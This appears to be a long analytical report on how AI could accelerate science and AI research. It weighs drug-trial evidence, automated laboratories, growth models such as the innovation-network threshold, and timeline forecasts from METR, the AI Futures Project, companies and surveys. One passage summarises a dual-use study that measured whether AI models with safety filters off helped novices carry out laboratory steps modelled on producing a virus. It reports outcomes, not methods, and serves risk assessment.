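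One of the best tests so far is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety testing in about 18 months. In 2025 it published a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo had lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is encouraging but far from proof. By then the human trials had taken longer than the design, and Phase 3 was still to come.

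Other results are mixed. In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with heavy use of computation, had succeeded in Phase 3. Earlier that year, Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug it had identified using AI analysis of cell images, because longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit. All these drugs come from software of around 2020 or earlier. Trials take so long that there will be no comparable evidence about 2026 models for several years.

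Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biology researcher, thinks clinical trials could be much shorter. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he accepts that bureaucracy wastes time, but attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, he argues, could have approved in about two. One delay, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, was that the American regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice.

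The vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because so many people were catching COVID that a difference between the two groups showed up within months. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would need years of follow-up even if it worked perfectly. Researchers could shorten the follow-up with an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the disease, or with cell models and simulations that predict how patients will respond. Amodei expects AI to help develop these methods, but researchers would first have to check each one against what happens to real patients, and that initial check is slow.

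### Robots and novices in the laboratory

Automated laboratories could speed up the stages before human trials. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab, robots mix and heat powders, and software identifies the product from its X-ray pattern and chooses the next recipe. In 2023 the lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who re-examined the data argued that none of the materials was new, largely because the automatic X-ray analysis had misidentified the products.

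OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and reported the results in early 2026. The model designed experiments to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, received the data and designed the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost had fallen by about 40%. People still prepared the supplies and loaded the machines. The task suited automation because each reaction takes hours, the robots can run hundreds side by side, and the result is a single number, none of which is true of an experiment on ageing mice.

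Without robots, AI can still tell people what to do, and Amodei expects it to direct experiments the way a senior scientist directs graduate students. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a modest version of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off.

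Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few finished that the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect, and within its margin of error, AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled the tasks, which estimated a typical gain of about 1.4-fold but couldn't rule out no gain.

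The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for joining pieces of DNA. Participants with AI therefore ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it.

The effect was much larger on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Later models make fewer mistakes with sequences, so a repeat of the laboratory trial might well show a clearer benefit. The trial is also weak evidence about experienced biologists, who already have the manual skills and could benefit more from good advice. It does show that high scores on biology questions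 are poor predictors of laboratory performance.

### Better chips and more chips

The software feedback assumes a fixed supply of chips. Two slower loops would increase it:

- **Chip technology.** AI designs chips that do more computing per dollar, which can run more AI researchers, who design still better chips.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots help build more chip factories and power plants, and the extra chips run more AI workers, who build more factories.

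Both loops are slower than the software loop. A new chip design takes months to manufacture and test before it can be used in quantity, and a new factory takes years to build and needs specialised machines from a few suppliers. A company can do software research alone, but as Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) points out, AI could speed up the supply of chips only if firms throughout the industry, and probably their suppliers, adopted it.

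The slower loops are nevertheless more likely to keep accelerating once they start. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments. Software and chip technology rank lower because both need new ideas, which get harder to find, although chip research has historically suffered less from this than most fields. Chip production can grow by copying existing factories. Twice as many factories produce twice as many chips, and if the larger AI workforce finds any improvement at all, output more than doubles.

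MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the production loop to all of industry. If robots could mine, build and assemble, they could make more robots and the factories to produce them, and human labour would no longer limit growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an *industrial explosion*, and expect scarce natural resources to stop it eventually. They wrote when robots were nowhere near capable of this, and said a general-purpose robot was about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. They expect better AI to solve the control problem and mass production to bring down the price, as it did for solar panels, which now cost less than a two-hundredth of their 1976 price per watt. But people would have to build the first generations of robots, so growth would start fairly gradually.

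### The innovation-network model

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, combine these loops in a model of the whole economy. The number of AI workers in it depends on how much the economy has invested in chips, how much computing each dollar of chips provides, and how efficiently the software uses that computing. AI workers then do part of the work in every sector:

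- In software research, they make the same computing run more AI workers.
- In chip research, they make each dollar buy more computing.
- In the production of goods and services, they raise output, which pays for more chips and more research.

Each link adds AI workers who can go to any of the sectors, so an improvement in one helps the others. A simplified version of the condition for explosive growth, which leaves out research on other technologies, is

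f(goods) + r(chips) × f(chips) + r(software) × f(software) > 1

- f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does.
- r is the returns to research effort in that sector, as in the software-only model.

Suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1%. If AI does 10% of the tasks in chip research, research effort there rises by 0.1%. Chip research has had an r of about 5, according to historical figures from Bloom, Jones and colleagues, so chips eventually become 0.5% better. The formula adds up these effects across all sectors. If the total is above 1%, the extra workers lead to a further increase larger than the first, and growth accelerates.

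With an r of 5 for chips and 1.2 for software, and the same f everywhere, the left side is 7.2 × f, so growth becomes explosive when AI does about 14% of tasks. The full model gives 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, adds that automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. It also reports that automating a task in chip research contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in goods production.

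The model matters most for the dispute over software. If r for software is 0.8, a software explosion dies out even when AI does all the research. But if AI also does 5% of the tasks in the other two sectors, the total is 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.1, which is above the threshold. A software loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration alone can therefore do so when combined with two slow physical loops.

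An economy can cross the threshold long before anything dramatic happens. Imagine an economy that grows by 4% a year, in which each 1% of growth raises the growth rate by a thousandth of itself, from 4% to 4.004%. This growth is explosive in the model's sense, because output eventually becomes infinite, but that takes 250 years. After the first 25 years, growth has risen only to 4.4%, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary good period. If each 1% of growth raised the growth rate by a hundredth of itself, output would become infinite after 25 years. Davidson and colleagues say that near the threshold the process may take many decades. In their simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, it takes less than six years.

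The low threshold also depends on an optimistic assumption. The basic model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which leaves out bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti, who include them, estimate that the acceleration from automation would leave output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. So the 13% threshold is better read as a lower limit than as a forecast. How fast AI takes over the remaining tasks matters more, and the model doesn't predict that.

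### Four views of how fast the effects spread

Amodei expects science to accelerate enormously, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect institutions to determine the pace.

| | Main expectation | Prediction the others don't share |
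|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Medicine itself speeds up about tenfold, in spite of clinical trials |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in a decade | The total speeds up tenfold even if medicine stands still, and an industrial explosion follows |
| Epoch AI | Widespread automation of jobs drives growth | AI takes over a large share of ordinary jobs before science accelerates much |
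| Kapoor and colleagues | Capabilities rise quickly, but people and organisations adapt slowly | The same AI brings large or small benefits depending on how far institutions reform |

Amodei's tenfold figure starts from his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing with CRISPR, accounts for over half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Amodei concludes that many brilliant AI biologists could make such discoveries ten times as often, many of them in parallel. He is very sceptical that AI could produce a hundred years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

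If half of progress sped up tenfold and the other half not at all, the overall pace would rise 5.5-fold, enough for 55 years of progress in ten. That is still within his range, so the forecast doesn't require every part of biology to accelerate. His inference from missed opportunities is weaker. A discovery looks obvious afterwards, and nobody counts the equally plausible ideas that failed. If those ideas can only be ruled out in the laboratory, more brilliant biologists would mostly lengthen the queue for experiments. The results he lists, including the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years, also depend on the trials keeping up.

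MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort would have to grow for technology to advance ten times as fast for a decade. In the past, the number of researchers grew by about 4% a year, and technology advanced at a roughly steady rate. In their version of the standard growth model, the tenfold speed-up requires research effort to rise 21.5-fold immediately and then by another 40% every year as ideas get harder to find, a 620-fold increase in total. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for shortages of equipment and physical labour. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

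The size of that margin depends on the form of the model. Their adjustment for equipment again assumes an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were 0.7, as estimated for American manufacturing, and thinking made up 70% of research, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort at most 17-fold while equipment and physical labour stayed fixed. That is less than the increase they need on the first day. They also report Trammell's suggestion that research gets harder to divide up as the number of researchers grows. On that assumption, the ten-million-fold increase only just produces a century of progress in a decade, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Their best reply is that physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed, because companies would have strong reasons to buy more equipment and build robots. The forecast then depends on how soon industry can expand as well as on the size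 of the AI workforce.

Their second reply is that slow progress in some fields doesn't limit the total. A century's worth of progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could arrive in ten years while particle physicists wait for a new accelerator. This is convincing if one measures progress by adding up discoveries, but someone waiting for a cure would measure it by whether the cure arrives.

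An Epoch AI essay disputes the economic importance of research itself. US output per hour worked grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and the essay attributes only about 0.4 percentage points of that to research and development. Most of the rest came from more equipment, better management and learning on the job. If AI made research ten times as productive and changed nothing else, growth would rise to about 5.5% a year, which is very fast for a rich country but far below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive. Wages for ordinary work are about 20 times what the country spends on research labour, so companies have more to gain from automating ordinary work. Measured growth leaves out a lot of what Amodei cares about, though, since a cure for a disease can be worth far more to people than it adds to output.

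The essay also argues that science is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, it finds that only six require nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett expect mass automation to come before the full automation of science, because an AI that could do the scientist's whole job could do most other jobs too. The biology trial fits this view. But in 2026, models solved famous mathematics problems while people still did most ordinary office work. The order in which AI takes over jobs therefore seems to depend on the field, with research that needs no laboratory coming early.

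Kapoor and colleagues agree with the other three that AI is a transformative technology. Two of them argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even electricity and the internet were "normal" in their sense, meaning that people shaped and absorbed them through existing institutions. In November 2026 they use drugs as their example. They ask what prevents regulators from accepting computer-based tests and how the approval process could change, whereas many sceptics answer the promise of rapid cures only by pointing to clinical trials.

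This is close to Amodei's hope for better trials, but he expects AI to get around most of the obstacles within a decade, whereas they expect that people will have to remove them. The COVID vaccines support both sides. Regulators and companies moved several times faster than usual, which shows that much of the normal delay isn't physical, but they did so during a global emergency and for a handful of products. A tenfold rise in new drugs would require something similar for every disease at once, with enough patients, trial staff and factories for all of them.

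## Forecasts of when research will be automated

How soon any of this could happen depends mostly on when AI can do research with little or no help from people. Forecasters have given dates from 2027 to the second half of the century. The dates differ because forecasters disagree about AI and because many of them are forecasting different events. "Automated research" can mean that AI replaces a company's programmers, that it does 99% of research tasks, or that it makes even the best human researchers unnecessary, and these could happen years apart.

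### Biological anchors

The most influential early forecast was a draft report that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. AI had almost no research ability at the time, so there was no trend to extend. Cotra started instead from the one thing known to be capable of research, the human brain, and asked when a developer could afford a training run on a comparable scale. Her method, known as *biological anchors*, has four steps:

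1. Estimate how much training compute is needed. The lowest anchor was about 10^24 operations, roughly what a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest was about 10^41, a guess at what all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, which used early scaling laws to work out how much data a brain-sized network would need.
2. Reduce the requirement over time as algorithms improve.
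3. Estimate how much compute a developer could buy each year, given falling chip prices and rising budgets.
4. For each year, calculate the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

The resulting probability distribution had a median around 2050 and was very wide, because the anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Critics objected that the brain is a poor guide to what a machine with a completely different design would require.

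Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress turned out to be far too cautious. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, or reduce it about 16-fold in a decade. If software efficiency triples every year, as several later estimates suggest, the reduction over the same period is 59,000-fold. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, even if it couldn't yet do most other work. By 2026 she was basing her forecasts on measurements of AI research itself.

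### Extrapolating the time horizon

Many forecasters now extend METR's trend in time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They have to choose a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR measured a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. From there, a horizon of one month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, one year (about 2,000 hours) is 7, and ten years is 10.3. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days for the long-run trend and 135 days for 2025. Chan and colleagues use about three months for the period since 2024.

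| Target horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Every 135 days | Every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | February 2027 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year | January 2028 | November 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten years | November 2028 | January 2030 | March 2032 |

All nine dates start from the same measurement but span five years. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take several months. At their doubling time, AI would go from 16 hours of work to six months by October 2027, so their date allows for some delay.

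The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes 135 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten-year horizon arrives in September 2028, or in June 2032 if each takes 10% longer. The data are noisy and cover only a few years, so they can't rule out either possibility.

The starting point is uncertain too, because horizons depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. That gap is more than five doublings, or about two years at 135 days per doubling. A forecaster who thinks AI research is mostly easy-to-check work should therefore expect automation about two years earlier than one who thinks it resembles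 the companies' typical tasks.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which automated research leads to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasting model simulates a feedback loop. More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and gives it better research taste, both of which speed up research, and faster research raises effective compute. The model gives dates for a series of milestones:

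- An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The first version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, because he and his colleagues had chosen a shorter doubling time and a lower target horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.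 They added two other ways to set this requirement, including one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

They also offered a simple version, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was already 4 in August, as Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring, and the doubling time is 3.5 months, the date is May 2027. If uplift was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and the doubling time is still five months, the date is spring 2030.

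The three forecasters built their models together, but they gave these methods different weights and adjusted the results by judgment. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In November, METR attributed most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had given that less than a 4% chance three months earlier. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

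| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research Claude automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

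The methods' agreement is less impressive than it looks because they all rely on data about Anthropic, most of which is METR's estimate or the company's own surveys and ratings. If the true acceleration is closer to the 1.4-fold that METR found when it included all developers, AI's contribution would be about 1.3-fold, at the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The February 2027 date is the most fragile, because very few of the model's runs match a 1.7-fold speed-up, and those that do have unusually aggressive settings. An error in the 1.7-fold figure would therefore move the date a lot.

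Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws an even stronger conclusion from METR's assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' time and computing for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. However, Redwood Research's formula gave a speed-up of only about 3.8 from the same assessment, and Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence.

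### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures model has 33 parameters. METR's Thomas Kwa thought it too sensitive to one of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder and could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its central assumption is an S-shaped curve:

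f = 1 / (1 + e^(–v × ln(E / H)))

- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- E is the effective compute of the best AI.
- H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v sets how quickly more effective compute leads to more automation.

In the model, AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. The model assumes that AI's share is never the bottleneck, so the labour speed-up is 1/(1–f).

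Within METR's range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation requires between 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full simulation also includes the speed-up from automation, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slower growth in computing after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation was in 2032, and it projected 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

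Kwa made several cautious assumptions in his model, including that AI never does all the research and that superhuman research taste brings no extra acceleration. He wrote the model in about 15 hours and calls its inputs educated guesses. But after trying variations, he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

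Evidence from late 2026 already suggests that the 2032 date may be too late. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which in this model would mean that AI does 92% of the tasks. Even if AI did 50% of them in January, the highest value METR considered, the model's fastest setting gives only about 80% by November. Either the staff are overestimating the uplift or automation is well ahead of the model. Developers judged their own speed poorly in METR's 2025 trial, so overestimation probably explains a good part of the gap.

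### Dates from companies and their staff

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had set internal goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them.

OpenAI's data from the autumn of 2026 suggest that it roughly met the first goal for some kinds of work. Its agents could finish many tasks of a few hours without help, but they often needed help with longer ones and did very little of the planning. A human intern also needs help and rarely sets the agenda, so someone could reasonably judge the goal either met or missed. The 2028 target is less ambiguous, because a "true" researcher would have to choose problems and recover from failed approaches without supervision.

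Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. That is a bold forecast if he means AI that designs its own successor. But he may mean only a compounding speed-up at AI companies, which METR's assessment suggests may already have begun.

Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Dario Amodei describes such AI as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls it imprecise and expects it to be wrong. With the deadline months away, AI has met Amodei's standard in parts of mathematics but not in most fields.

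### Surveys

Surveys of AI researchers have usually given later dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. But the combined forecast for when machines could take over every occupation was 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

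Wording can have an even larger effect on small probabilities. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a survey on human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percent gave a median of 5%, but those who were shown examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a chance 750,000 times lower.

More recent surveys use measurable milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed three groups in spring 2026 on when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), 2030 among experts, and 2037 among members of the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. If that doubled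 every 210 days, the old and slower rate, it would reach eight hours by September 2027, so most respondents must have expected a slowdown or a problem with the test.

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) surveyed eight people experienced in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

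The groups then said how their probabilities of a threefold acceleration would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters raised theirs to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The experts would have gone above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted even that.

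The superforecasters and experts disagreed more about consequences. They were asked how likely various events were, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. For every such event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. With 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have been different.

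### How past forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most people had expected too little:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
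| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| First AI solution to a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

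*AI 2027* also did well for such an aggressive scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the *AI 2027* team put the figure at 70% to 90%. They interpret METR's assessment as showing that the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

### From benchmark forecasts to transformative AI

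This record gives good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress on benchmarks, but much less reason to adopt the most optimistic forecasters' dates.

The misses in the table aren't independent. Todd attributes many of his to one mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who assumed the new trend would continue would have done well on nearly every question. But that success would be closer to one correct prediction than to five, and it would be little evidence that they know whether AI research will accelerate again.

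The forecasts were also more accurate for outcomes less closely tied to benchmarks. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So AI can reach a benchmark score years earlier than forecast without changing the economy earlier. A date for transformative AI depends on both when AI reaches certain scores and how long it then takes to have large effects in practice. Nobody has a track record of predicting the second step for research, because no technology has yet automated it.

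Errors are also larger in longer-range forecasts. If Todd's six-to-18-month rule held for these, OpenAI would meet its March 2028 goal, set 29 months in advance, between March 2028 and early 2033. But the rule comes from short forecasts, mostly about things that scaling was already improving, and it may not hold for research taste.

AI forecasters face the same difficulty. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of question. The date of automated research is far from a standard question, since there are no past cases to learn from and people don't agree on what would count as an answer.
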